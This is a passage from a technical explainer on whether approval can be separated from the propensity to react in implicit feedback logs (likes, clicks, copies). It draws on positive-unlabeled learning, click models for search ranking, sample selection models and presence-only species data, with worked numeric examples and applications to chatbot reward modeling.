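Even an exact average approval rate can mislead if the propensity to react varies. Suppose half of a chatbot's traffic is factual questions and half is casual chat. Readers approve of 40% of the factual answers, and 20% of those who approve press like, perhaps because they want to find the answer again. They approve of 80% of the chat, but only 2.5% of those who approve press like.

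| | Factual questions | Casual chat | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True approval a | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| True propensity e₊ | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| Like rate u | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Estimated approval u/c | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The operator knows from a perfect poll that 60% of readers approve. Dividing the average like rate of 0.05 by 0.60 gives c = 0.083, the true share of approvers who press like. Dividing each like rate by c gives an approval rate of 96% for factual questions and 24% for chat. These estimates have the right average but rank the two kinds of answer in the wrong order. An operator who trusted them would try to improve the chat answers, which readers already approve of more often.

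Training a model with the unbiased loss leads to the same mistake. Bekker and colleagues derive a formula in which the bias depends on the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one. Here the loss counts each factual approval 2.4 times and each chat approval 0.3 times.

If we don't assume that the propensity to react is constant, the poll rules out very little. Approval of factual answers and chat must average 60%, but approval of factual answers alone could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

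Knowing the average sometimes exposes a false assumption. If 30% of the satisfied readers of factual answers had pressed like, the same calculation would have put approval of those answers at 103%, and the operator would have known something was wrong. The actual estimates, 96% and 24%, are both possible, so the operator can't tell from them that anything is wrong.

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a test for constant propensity. It estimates the number of positive cases from the class prior, then adds the unlabeled cases most similar to the labeled ones until the group reaches that size. If the labeled cases don't look like a random draw from this group, the test rejects the assumption. In the chatbot example, the group would contain all of the factual questions and a fifth of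 the chat, making it 83% factual. That is close to the 80% among likes, but only 33% of the true approvals are factual. No test based on this log and the poll could detect the varying propensity, because a chatbot with 96% approval on factual questions, 24% on chat and a constant propensity would produce exactly the same data. Teisseyre and colleagues' test works best when features separate positives from negatives clearly, and it often raises false alarms when the class prior is set too high.

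Bekker and Davis measured how much knowing the average propensity helps when propensity varies. In 12 tasks, they trained models to distinguish newsgroup posts by topic and made the chance of a label depend on three words, so that it ranged from about 13% to 73%. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many positives a model finds with how many of its finds are correct. Models that assumed a constant propensity and estimated it averaged 0.60. Giving them the true average propensity raised the score to 0.65, and giving a model the true propensity of every post raised it to 0.69. Knowing the average therefore closed about half of the gap between estimating a constant propensity and knowing the propensity of every post. Unlike the chatbot example, none of these tasks had propensities arranged to oppose approval.

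The average is reliable only for the traffic the operator measured it on. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) studies how to re-estimate the class prior for a new population, where it may differ. An operator might instead keep c = 0.083 and track approval through the like rate. Suppose factual questions grow from 50% to 60% of the traffic. True approval falls from 60% to 56%, but the average like rate rises to 5.6%, so the operator's estimate of approval rises to 67%.

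A second poll, limited to readers of chat, would correct the original estimates by showing 80% approval for chat, which implies 40% approval for factual questions. But each additional kind of item with its own propensity to react would need another poll.

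## What if different things drive approval and reacting?

An operator could avoid polling the readers of every kind of answer if different things made people react and approve. Suppose people press like less often on a phone than on a computer because the button is smaller, but the device doesn't affect what they think of an answer. If the same answer then gets a lower like rate on phones, the difference must come from the propensity to react, while any difference between two answers on the same device must come from approval.

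We write x for the features that affect only approval and t for the features that affect only reacting. The like rate is then

u(x, t) = a(x)·e(t)

where e(t) is approvers' propensity to react, e₊, under condition t. Economists call the assumption that a variable affects one of the two but not the other an *exclusion restriction*. This equation contains two of them, since x must not affect reacting and t must not affect approval. Positive-unlabeled learning can do without the second, but it then needs another strong assumption. Methods for search clicks use both.

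### When a few known features drive reacting

Bekker and Davis (2018) let the propensity vary, but only with certain recorded features, called *propensity attributes*, which the analyst has to name in advance. They call this assumption "selected at random". Approval may depend on every feature, including the propensity attributes, so the like rate is a(x, t)·e(t). For example, if the device is the only propensity attribute, phone and computer users may differ in their tastes as well as in how readily they react.

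The list of propensity attributes must leave something out, because if every item could have its own propensity, the ambiguity of a single like button would return. Bekker and colleagues expect many real lists to be short, because the person choosing examples to label may not have had all the features or may not have understood some of them, such as raw sensor readings. These reasons apply better to a hired labeler than to someone with a like button, who has just read the whole answer.

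Given the list, an analyst can divide the log into *strata*, groups of cases with the same propensity attributes. The propensity is constant within each stratum, so the methods for constant propensity apply there. Suppose that 2% of phone readers press like on travel tips and 1% on poems, while 12% of computer readers press like on the tips and 4% on the poems. Phone readers then approve of the tips twice as often as the poems, and computer readers three times as often.

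Comparing phone readers with computer readers is harder, because each stratum has its own unknown constant. Bekker and Davis fix the constants by assuming that every stratum contains some kind of item that is certain to be positive. If everyone approves of the travel tips, the propensity e is 2% on phones and 12% on computers, and 50% of phone readers and 33% of computer readers approve of the poems. But if only 60% of computer readers approve of the tips, e is 20% on computers, and only 20% of computer readers approve of the poems.

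Bekker and Davis consider this requirement plausible for their web pages with "buy" buttons. It is harder to think of an answer that every phone reader and every computer reader is sure to like. The number of strata also doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes produce 1,024 strata, and a continuous attribute can't be divided this way at all.

Their algorithm, SAR-EM, avoids dividing the log. It trains one model that predicts approval from all the features and another that predicts the propensity from the propensity attributes alone. "EM" stands for expectation maximization, a general method that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting models to those estimates. In terms of likes, it works as follows:

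1. Assume a constant propensity to begin with. Train a model to predict likes, and choose the constant that makes the highest predicted approval rate 100%.
2. Calculate the probability that each silent reader approves, which is a(1−e)/(1−a·e). For a = 0.6 and e = 0.2, it is 0.55.
3. Refit the approval model. Each like counts as one approval, and this silent reader counts as 0.55 of an approval and 0.45 of a disapproval.
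4. Refit the propensity model to approvers only. Each like is an approver who reacted, and the silent reader is 0.55 of an approver who didn't.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the propensities stop changing.

In step 2, the algorithm shrinks the propensities to avoid the solution e = 1, which pushes the approval estimates up toward certainty. Bekker and Davis argue that if approval and propensity both change smoothly from one stratum to the next, certainty in most strata may be enough. But because the algorithm itself pushes the estimates toward certainty, near-certain approval in its output is not evidence that approval is in fact nearly certain.

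Bekker and colleagues add that the method works best when the features clearly separate positives from negatives. Otherwise, they advise keeping the estimated propensities and retraining the approval model, weighting each like by 1/e.

### The same result in two positions

On a page of search results, a result's position is a promising candidate for t, since people look at the first result more often than the tenth. The *position-based model* assumes that someone clicks on a result if they look at its position and find the result attractive. The click rate is the product of these two probabilities, so e(t) is the chance that someone looks at position t.

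Click rates fall steeply down the page. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) simulates clicks for the Chinese search engine Baidu and describes the simulated click rates as very close to those in the real logs. The simulated rates fall from 42% in position 1 to 16% in position 2 and 4% in position 10. These figures don't isolate the effect of position, because search engines are designed to put their best results at the top.

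We can measure the effect of position if one result appears in two positions. Suppose 40% of users click on result A in position 1 and 20% click on it in position 2. A is equally attractive in both positions, so people must look at position 2 half as often as position 1. Result B has only appeared in position 2, where 30% of users clicked on it. In position 1, 30%/0.5 = 60% would have clicked on it, so B outranks A, even though A has the highest click rate in the log.

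This identifies attractiveness up to scale. If all users look at position 1, 40% find A attractive and 60% find B attractive. If fewer look, both percentages are higher by the same factor, and B's reaches 100% if 60% of users look.

Attractiveness is also not quite approval, because people decide whether to click before reading the page. *CLAX* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025), which presents a software library of click models, avoids the usual word "relevance" for this reason. One model in the library includes a separate probability that a user is satisfied after clicking.

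### Which positions need to share a result?

Chen and colleagues proved exactly when this method works, using what they call an identifiability graph. The graph has a dot for every position and a line between two dots if at least one result has appeared in both positions. The attractiveness of all results is identified up to scale if and only if the lines connect every dot to every other, directly or through other dots.

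A connected graph is enough because each line gives the ratio of two propensities, as result A did for positions 1 and 2, and multiplying the ratios along a path gives the ratio for any two positions. If people look at position 2 half as often as position 1, and at position 3 two fifths as often as position 2, they look at position 3 one fifth as often as position 1. We can then divide each click rate by its position's propensity relative to position 1 and compare any two results.

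Now suppose the dots form two separate groups. We could halve the attractiveness of every result in one group and double the propensities of its positions, and no click rate would change. But results in that group might move from above those in the other group to below them. (If doubling would push a propensity above 1, a smaller factor makes the same point.)

Suppose a third result, C, has appeared only in positions 3 and 4:

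| Click rate | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 0.40 | 0.20 | | |
| Result B | | 0.30 | | |
| Result C | | | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Result A appears in positions 1 and 2, and result C appears in positions 3 and 4, but no result appears in both pairs of positions. If people look at position 3 half as often as position 1, C's corrected click rate is 0.30, the lowest of the three results. If they look at it one fifth as often, C's rate is 0.75, the highest.

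One random swap is enough to separate a result's attractiveness from the effect of its position. The search engine shows A in position 3 for a random share of searches, and 8% of users click on it there. Since 40% click on A in position 1, people look at position 3 one fifth as often, which means C is the most attractive result. The searches must be chosen at random. If the engine moved A down only for users who were unlikely to want it, the drop from 40% to 8% would reflect both the change in position and the difference between users.

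A graph in K separate pieces needs only K−1 such links. Some links need much more data than others, because the variance of the estimated link is proportional to

(1/N)·(1/u₁ + 1/u₂ − 2)

where N is the number of times users see the result in each position and u₁ and u₂ are its click rates there. For A, with rates of 0.40 and 0.08, the bracket equals 13. For a result with a tenth of A's click rates it equals 148, so the search engine would have to show that result about eleven times as often to get an equally precise link. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the swaps with the lowest variance.

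If the operator can't run an experiment, Chen and colleagues suggest merging two positions, which means assuming that people look at them equally often. The error grows with the difference in how often people look at them. In our example, merging positions 2 and 3 would give C a corrected click rate of 0.30 and put it last.

They tested both repairs on simulated clicks with the graph in two pieces. Before the repairs, three standard correction methods predicted the clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates correlated with the truth at only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83. The quality of the click predictions therefore didn't show which estimates were wrong. All three correlations rose to at least 0.98 after a swap and to 0.975 after merging.

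Real logs can have the same problem. In TianGong-ST, a large public log of web searches, Chen and colleagues counted 20,704 conditions, each a combination of position and result type, and found that the graph had 2,900 separate pieces. In two other datasets, the graph was connected when they used positions alone, but it split into separate pieces when they also assigned each result a random context type, using 20 types in one dataset and 200 in the other.

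A more detailed description of what drives reacting therefore makes approval harder to identify, because any two conditions have fewer items in common. In the extreme case, every item has its own condition. A model in which every item is perfectly relevant and the conditions account for all differences in clicks would then fit the log exactly.

### Similar items instead of identical ones

A chatbot usually writes a new answer for every question, so the same answer seldom appears under two conditions. Comparing similar answers might work instead. Many companies already rank results with *two-tower models*, in which one neural network computes a relevance score from the features of the content and another computes a score from the position and other circumstances of the display. The model adds the scores and converts the sum into a click probability. When clicks are rare, this is almost the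 same as multiplying two factors. After training, the company discards the second network and ranks by relevance alone.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, proved that such a model can separate the two scores without any swaps, at least approximately. It needs items with similar features in different positions, such as a lentil soup recipe in position 1 and a bean soup recipe in position 2. The relevance score must also change smoothly with those features, so that similar items get similar scores. The error for a pair of positions is at most proportional to both the distance between the two items' features and how steeply the score can change.

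They confirmed this in simulations with a million search sessions and a fixed ranking. When the content network was of the right type, the model recovered the simulated effect of each position. A model with a separate relevance score for every item failed on the same data but succeeded once some rankings were random.

In practice, the two requirements conflict with accuracy. The more features a model uses, the less likely any two items are to be close in all of them, so Hager and colleagues recommend fewer features and simpler networks when random data is unavailable. But a model that leaves out something important predicts clicks badly, and they show that the ranking system that produced the log can make this problem worse.

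Suppose the ranking system puts a page near the top because it comes from a trusted publisher, and the two-tower model doesn't have that information. The page gets more clicks than its other features would predict, and the model attributes some of the extra clicks to its position. In one simulation, Hager and colleagues gave the ranking system all 136 features of each result and the model only the first 100. The estimated effects of position were wrong even with random rankings, and the error grew as the rankings became less random. When the model could represent the users' behavior exactly, the ranking system didn't affect the estimates.

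The proposed correction gives more weight to results in positions where they rarely appear. These weights reduced the extra error when some of the rankings were random. They had no effect when each result had appeared in only one position, and they never removed the error from the missing features themselves.

### Evidence from Baidu

Simulated users behave as the researchers program them to. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used data from real users in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. They had a Baidu log of more than 1.2 billion search sessions and experts' ratings of how relevant the results were to about 7,000 queries. They trained models on clicks, with and without corrections for position, and compared the models' rankings with the experts' ratings.

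The corrections made the models better at predicting clicks, but they didn't consistently improve the rankings. The researchers scored rankings by discounted cumulative gain, which is higher when relevant results are near the top and is about 6.7 for a random order. The best language model trained from scratch on the clicks had no correction and scored 8.48, while two corrected versions of it scored 7.45 and 7.80. One correction raised a weaker model's score from 7.25 to 7.46. In a separate comparison of smaller models, an old formula that matches words in the query to words on the page outperformed every model trained on clicks.

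The corrections may still recover what users want. Experts may disagree with users about which results are relevant. The experts also rated results from far down the list that users would never have seen, and only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training log.

Hager and colleagues consider it unlikely that the problem was a lack of identification, because four ways of estimating the effect of position gave similar answers. But all four assume the position-based model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of them compare clicks on the same result in different positions, and the fourth compares results with similar features. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that the positions probably differed because Baidu used information the log doesn't record. If that information was related to relevance, the four estimates could agree and still be wrong.

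The position-based model may also be too simple. In *CLAX*, Hager and colleagues trained a range of click models on more than a billion Baidu sessions, including one in which the chance of looking at a result also depends on where the user last clicked. They found that the more complex models can rank results better than two-tower models. *RewardRank* (2025) trained on whether a page of Baidu results got any clicks and scored 8.42, compared with 8.23 for an uncorrected method and 7.88 for the better of two methods corrected for position. Users may also differ from one another, but the public Baidu log can't show this because it has no information about them.

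Most click models also give a single estimate for each quantity, with no indication of how many other values would fit equally well. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) instead estimates a probability distribution for the attractiveness of each result and the effect of each position. A wide distribution is meant to warn the operator that an estimate is unreliable. But the paper shows that its training objective can always reach its maximum by putting all the probability on one best-fitting value, so a narrow distribution doesn't prove that a quantity is identified, and the widths are at best a rough guide.

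### Randomly chosen songs

Recommender systems allow a better test because researchers can ask people to rate items chosen at random. Saito and colleagues used the Yahoo radio data, in which listeners rated random songs on request, and treated four or five stars as approval. Their model multiplies a user's chance of seeing an item by its relevance to them, and their method divides each click by the estimated chance that the listener had come across the song. On the random songs, its top-five recommendations scored 20.4% higher than those of an earlier method that also modeled exposure. For the less popular half of the songs, the improvement over the best competing method was 11.8%.

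The result shows that a correction can improve rankings, as judged by users themselves. But the exposure estimates came from popularity, which is partly a result of approval. Saito and colleagues set each song's propensity to the square root of its clicks divided by the most popular song's clicks. Suppose 20% of listeners click on the most popular song and 5% on another. The second song's propensity is √0.25 = 0.5, and dividing 5% by 0.5 gives a corrected rate of 10%. The most popular song has a propensity of 1, so its rate stays at 20%. Dividing by the square root always leaves the songs in their original order of popularity. The correction can therefore help a model learn which songs suit a particular listener, but it can't reveal that listeners as a whole would prefer an obscure song to a hit.

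*Counterfactual Implicit Feedback Modeling* (2025) addresses both difficulties with silence. Unclicked items are unlabeled, since the user would like some of them, and selectively missing, since popular items get more chances to be clicked. To estimate whether a user would click on an item if shown it, the method sorts pairs of users and items into four groups: those with a click, those where the user very probably saw the item, those where the user very probably didn't, and those where this is uncertain. It then learns from each group differently.

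The paper derives a limit on the learned model's error and reports experiments on public datasets. Still, the method has to estimate from the clicks who saw which item. If it wrongly infers that a user saw a song and ignored it, it will count a song the user never saw as one they rejected. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026), which searches recommendation data for items to use as negative examples, warns against interpreting its output as customers' unobserved dislike of a product.

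### When wording drives both

For a chatbot, the most important features are probably those of the answer's text, and they likely affect both approval and reacting. Readers judge an answer by its wording, which also determines what they can do with it. They can paste code into a program, but they may have no use for a copy of a sympathetic reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, note that users may copy satisfactory answers to factual questions but rarely copy open-ended conversation, however satisfied they are.

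Suppose that putting the steps of an answer in a numbered list raises approval from 60% to 80%, and raises the share of approvers who copy the answer from 5% to 10%. The copy rate then rises from 3% to 8%, a factor of 2.67. An analyst who assumes that lists affect only approval will conclude that approval rose by a factor of 2.67. One who assumes that lists affect only how often approvers copy will conclude that approval didn't change. Approval actually rose by a factor of 1.33, but the copy rates are equally consistent with all three conclusions.

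Leaving wording out of either the propensity model or the approval model would be wrong. But if both models can use every detail of the text, we can only learn the product a(x)·e(x), as with a single like button. In Chen and colleagues' graph, every answer would be its own condition, with no lines between them.

Varying something unrelated to the wording, such as the position of the copy button, doesn't get around this. Suppose an answer's wording multiplies the propensity to copy by some factor g(x). The copy rate is then

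u(x, t) = a(x)·g(x)·e(t)

and comparing positions of the button identifies only the product a(x)·g(x), up to scale. Say that 60% of readers approve of a plain explanation and 40% approve of a code sample, but approvers are twice as likely to copy code. With the button at the top, 20% of the explanation's approvers copy it, and with the button at the bottom, 10% do.

| | Approval | Copy rate, button at top | Copy rate, button at bottom |
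|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Code sample | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Both answers have appeared under both conditions, so the graph is connected. Moving the button halves both copy rates, as the equation u(x, t) = a(x)·e(t) predicts. If the rates had changed by different factors, we would know the equation was wrong, but this check finds no problem. The method's estimates therefore imply that readers approve of the code sample a third more often than the explanation, when they actually approve of the explanation 50% more often than the code sample.

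## Can the assumed shape of the curves separate the two?

If wording affects both approval and reacting, moving the copy button doesn't reveal how much wording affects each. Another approach is to assume that each probability follows a particular kind of curve as the features of an answer change. Multiplying the two curves gives the like rate, and sometimes only one pair of curves could have produced it. Economists call this *identification by functional form*.

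### Selected wages and silent trainees

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, studied women's work. Researchers see wages only for women who have jobs, and those women are not a random sample. In the same way, an operator sees star ratings only from people who leave one. In terms of ratings, Heckman's model has two equations:

rating = β₀ + β₁x + ε

a person leaves the rating if γ₀ + γ₁x + η > 0

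The terms ε and η stand for everything about the person that x leaves out. They may be correlated, for instance because unusually pleased people are also unusually willing to rate. If they follow a joint normal distribution, the average recorded rating is

β₀ + β₁x + k·λ(γ₀ + γ₁x)

where k depends on the correlation and λ is a known curve. An analyst can estimate γ₀ and γ₁ from who left a rating, calculate λ for each case, and add it to the regression as an extra variable.

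If no variable affects only the decision to rate, the correction works only because λ is curved and β₁x is straight. Where few people respond, λ is almost straight too. For example, at three evenly spaced values of x where 2.3%, 0.6% and 0.13% of people leave a rating, λ is 2.37, 2.82 and 3.28. A straight line from the first to the last would pass through 2.83 in the middle. At a chatbot's reaction rates, the correction therefore depends on a difference of about 0.01.

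*Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) explains that the standard sample selection model needs either a variable that affects selection but not the outcome, or an assumed distribution for the errors. That paper and *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) propose methods that need neither, but these methods still restrict the form of the equations.

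A like button records less than a star rating because it never shows disapproval. The economist Dale Poirier analyzed this kind of record in 1980. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier, 2014) describes his earlier model as one with two yes-or-no variables, where the analyst sees only their product. *The Cost of Partial Observability in the Bivariate Probit Model* (Ho, 1982) gives the example of a trainee who stays with a company only if the company offers a job and the trainee wants it. When a trainee leaves, the record doesn't show who said no. Similarly, when a user doesn't press the like button after a chatbot's answer, the record doesn't show whether they disapproved of the answer or approved but didn't react.

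Poirier's model also assumes normal errors, so each probability follows an S-shaped curve called a probit. Ho found that the model is identified except in special cases, such as when neither probability varies with the features or when both have the same coefficients. Near those cases the estimates are very imprecise. Even elsewhere, observing only the product greatly reduces precision, though much of it is restored if one of the two decisions is also observed separately.

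Other accounts are stricter. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) states that the model needs a variable that affects one decision and not the other. Wiggins and Poi, in *Bivariate probit with partial observability and a single dependent variable*, advise users of the statistics program Stata that the model is particularly hard to estimate when both equations contain the same variables, and may not be identified. Part of the disagreement may arise because Ho tested whether small changes in the coefficients would change the data. That test can't detect a very different set of coefficients that fits equally well.

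### Two logistic curves

Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Joint estimation of posterior probability and propensity score function*, proved a result for positive-unlabeled data. They assume that approval and the propensity to react both follow logistic curves:

a(x) = σ(β₀ + β·x) and e₊(x) = σ(γ₀ + γ·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If another pair of logistic curves has the same product for every real value of every feature, it must consist of the same two curves, possibly in the other order.

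To see why, write s and t for the two expressions in parentheses, β₀ + β·x and γ₀ + γ·x. One divided by the like rate is

1/u = (1 + e⁻ˢ)(1 + e⁻ᵗ) = 1 + e⁻ˢ + e⁻ᵗ + e⁻⁽ˢ⁺ᵗ⁾

Exponentials that grow at different rates can't match each other over an unlimited range, so an exact curve for 1/u determines the separate terms, and therefore s and t.

The theorem requires features that vary over the whole range of real numbers. With a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer contains code, there are only two observed rates of likes for four unknown coefficients. At least one of the curves must also change with x, a condition missing from the theorem, because if both are constant, only their product can be estimated. Both expressions must also be linear. If approval peaks at a medium length and then declines, a logistic curve in length is wrong, and so are any conclusions drawn from its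 shape.

### Which curve is approval?

Since s and t are interchangeable in the formula for 1/u, we can't tell from the log which of them belongs to approval. Suppose 40% of readers approve of a short answer and 10% of those press like, while 80% approve of a detailed answer and 6% of those press like. The like rates are 4% and 4.8%. If we swap the approval rates with the rates of pressing like, 10% approve of the short answer and 6% of the detailed one. The like rates stay the same, but the short answer now has the higher approval rate.

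An exclusion restriction would show which curve is which. For example, if the device affects only reacting, then the curve that changes with the device must be the propensity. Furmańczyk and colleagues instead assume that the coefficients for approval have the larger sum of absolute values. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, use the same kind of rule in their theory. They fit both curves and swap them if the one labeled approval has the smaller sum.

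This rule is risky when feedback is sparse. In Furmańczyk and colleagues' version, the sum includes the intercepts β₀ and γ₀. If a typical answer has its features set to zero, 60% of readers approve of it, and 1% of those approvers react, then β₀ is only 0.4 while γ₀ is −4.6. The rule then picks the wrong curve unless approval depends far more strongly on the features than reacting does. The sums also depend on units, so measuring length in pages instead of words could change the result. An operator would do better to assume that the higher curve is approval, which is plausible when reactions are rare, but this also requires knowledge from outside the log.

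The method is also hard to carry out because the measure of fit can have several peaks, so a search may stop at the wrong one. Furmańczyk and colleagues hid labels in two artificial and eight real datasets, then tried fitting the product directly. This did worse than their second method, which alternates between fitting approval to all the cases and fitting propensity to the likely positives. They suspect that the search caused the worse results.

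A cruder version of the second method, which fixes each propensity halfway between the labeling rate and 1, did surprisingly well. On a diabetes dataset, it beat the other methods even when the propensity varied. But at a like rate of 0.2%, it would set the propensity to about 50% and estimate that 0.4% of readers approve. Its success on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that it would work for chatbots.

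### Information in the curvature

Exponential curves have no shape that could separate approval from propensity. If a = exp(β₀ + β₁x) and e₊ = exp(γ₀ + γ₁x), then

u = exp[(β₀ + γ₀) + (β₁ + γ₁)x]

and the log identifies only the sums β₀ + γ₀ and β₁ + γ₁. If each step in x multiplies the like rate by 1.8, approval might grow by a factor of 1.5 and the propensity by 1.2, or the other way round.

A logistic curve is almost exponential while the probability is low, and departs noticeably from that shape only as the probability rises. In the following two accounts of the same log, the propensity is constant and approval follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1. Account A has a propensity of 0.10 and an intercept of −4, and account B has a propensity of 0.20 and an intercept of −4.69.

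| x | Approval, A | Like rate, A | Approval, B | Like rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.18% | 0.9% | 0.18% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 33.4% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 8.8% | 78.8% | 15.8% |

The difference between the like rates would reach two standard errors with about 15 million readers at x = 0, but with about 700 at x = 4. If the log contains only answers that few readers approve of, the shape of the curve reveals almost nothing about the level of approval.

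As x increases, approval approaches 100% and the like rate levels off at the propensity, as it does for an anchor set. Assuming a logistic curve guarantees that approval would approach 100% at large enough x, even if no answer in the log has approval near 100%.

### When reactions are rare

Even when approval is widespread, the assumed shape of the curves can't reliably separate it from the propensity to react if hardly anyone reacts. For a logistic curve, σ(t) = eᵗ·σ(−t), so an analyst can reverse the approval curve and multiply the propensity by eᵗ to keep their product the same. When the propensity is low, its own logistic curve is nearly exponential, so multiplying it by eᵗ gives almost exactly another logistic curve.

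| x | Approval, rising | Propensity | Likes per million readers | Approval, falling | Propensity | Likes per million readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.10% | 119 | 88% | 0.014% | 119 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.10% | 500 | 50% | 0.10% | 500 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10% | 881 | 12% | 0.73% | 875 |

Both accounts use two logistic curves, so Furmańczyk and colleagues' theorem implies that they could be told apart with unlimited data. But at x = 2, the difference between 881 and 875 would reach two standard errors only with more than 100 million readers. With fewer, the operator wouldn't know whether readers prefer answers with high x or low x. Assuming that the higher curve is approval doesn't help, because that is true in both accounts.

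For ratings, the same property can make two accounts exactly equivalent. Miao, Ding and Geng (2015), in *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data*, consider a normally distributed outcome y whose value affects how likely people are to report it. Let y be satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 1. In one account, average satisfaction is 1 and people respond with probability σ(y − 1.5), so satisfied people respond more. In the other, the average is 2 and the probability is σ(1.5 − y), so dissatisfied people respond more. Both predict the same number of responses and the same distribution of ratings.

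Miao and colleagues prove that knowing whether satisfied or dissatisfied people respond more would identify everything in this model. Existing studies of chatbots and customer service disagree about which group responds more.

A probit response curve, which gives Heckman's model, would also remove the ambiguity. So would a curve based on the t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails. Miao and colleagues note that the t curve with about seven or eight degrees of freedom approximates the logistic curve. Whether average satisfaction is identified can therefore depend on a choice between two response curves that look nearly the same.

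Features can help separate approval from the propensity to react. If average satisfaction and the response score both change linearly with the features x, the logistic model is ambiguous only for particular combinations of coefficients, which an analyst can test for. Even when the model is ambiguous, the data determine how average satisfaction changes with x, provided the spread of satisfaction is constant. An analyst can then rank values of x by average satisfaction without knowing its level. Likes don't guarantee this ranking, because they don't record how satisfied each person was.

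### The dispute over presence-only records

Ecologists have argued about a version of this problem for years. Museum collections record where people found a species but seldom where they looked and failed to find it, so researchers compare the recorded sites with a random sample of the landscape. If collectors are equally likely to record every place where the species lives, this comparison identifies the probability of presence up to an unknown constant factor. Likes identify approval in the same way when the propensity to react is constant.

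Lele and Keim proposed in 2006 that the shape of the curve could supply the missing scale. *Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data* (2012) also argued for formal statistical estimation from a random sample of presence records. Hastie and Fithian objected in 2013 that a logistic curve can't be distinguished from the same curve with every value halved using these data. In their example, the full curve reaches about 80% at the most suitable sites and the halved curve about 40%. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone repeated the example with large simulated samples in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* (2022). Lele and Keim's method returned the full curve whether the simulated data came from the full curve or the halved one.

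In *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, Sólymos and Lele (2015) defend the approach. They say it requires, roughly, that at least one feature be continuous and that the logarithm of the probability be a nonlinear function involving every unknown coefficient. Exponential curves fail this condition, and so do logistic curves multiplied by an unknown constant. Sólymos and Lele argue that researchers rarely use such curves, and that every statistical method depends on assumptions that might be wrong.

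Every method makes assumptions, but here the assumed shape is the only source of information about the level. How often researchers choose a logistic curve is also weak evidence about whether species follow one. For likes, a curve that levels off well below 100% is quite plausible.

Sólymos and Lele also discuss surveys in which an observer visits each site once. The observer records a species only if it is present and the observer notices it, so the recorded rate is the product of two probabilities, like a·e₊. They say that at least one of the two curves must satisfy their condition, and that the analyst can tell which curve is which only if different features affect presence and detection. Even then, they call estimation from a single yes-or-no survey "extremely difficult".

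Wang and colleagues tested Lele and Keim's method on curves that Sólymos and Lele had used as valid examples. With 5,000 presence records and 50,000 background sites, it worked well when the highest probability of presence was close to 100%. When the highest probability was between 75% and 83%, the estimates varied widely between simulations. Ten times as much data helped greatly with some curves and only slightly with others. For one type of curve, the method failed to reach a solution in 31.4% of runs, up from 2.2%.

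The estimates became much more stable when Wang and colleagues supplied the true probability of presence at the most suitable sites. A 10% error in that figure led to errors of around 10% in the results. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to poll the readers of one kind of answer.

### Flexible models

A logistic curve in a few features is too simple to describe how people respond to text, so an operator would probably use neural networks. A network that predicts a probability usually ends with a logistic function, but having one doesn't meet the conditions of Furmańczyk and colleagues' theorem, because the earlier layers can turn the features into almost any score. The network can therefore represent almost any approval curve.

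Making only the approval model flexible causes the same problem. Any logistic propensity curve that stays above the like rate then fits the log perfectly, with a(x) = u(x)/e₊(x). Miao and colleagues give similar examples for ratings, where knowing the form of the response curve isn't enough to identify the average rating if the ratings can have any distribution.

*PUe* (2026) estimates propensities with deep neural networks and adds a penalty during training to discourage degenerate estimates. Such a penalty can keep the model away from an absurd solution, such as a propensity of 1 for every item. But many reasonable solutions fit the data equally well, and the penalty then determines which one the model learns.

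Flexible models can also confuse the two curves in practice. In simulations of medical diagnosis, *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) fitted one model for whether patients had a condition and another for whether they received a label. Without suitable constraints, the labeling model captured whether patients had the condition. In a reward model with one network for approval and another for propensity, the same mistake would reward a chatbot for answers that prompt reactions.

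## What do instruments and shadow variables add?

An operator who doesn't want to rely on the shape of a curve can use another variable. An *instrument* changes people's propensity to react but is unrelated to whether they approve. A *shadow variable* is related to approval but has no further link to reacting once approval is known. Both help far more with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons than with a like button alone, because the thumbs-down button records disapproval.

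### A random reminder

Suppose a chatbot asks a random half of its readers to rate the answer they have just read. The request comes too late to affect what they think of the answer, and the random choice makes both halves equally likely to approve. Among readers who aren't asked, 5% press thumbs-up and 10% press thumbs-down. Among those who are asked, 11% press thumbs-up and 14% press thumbs-down.

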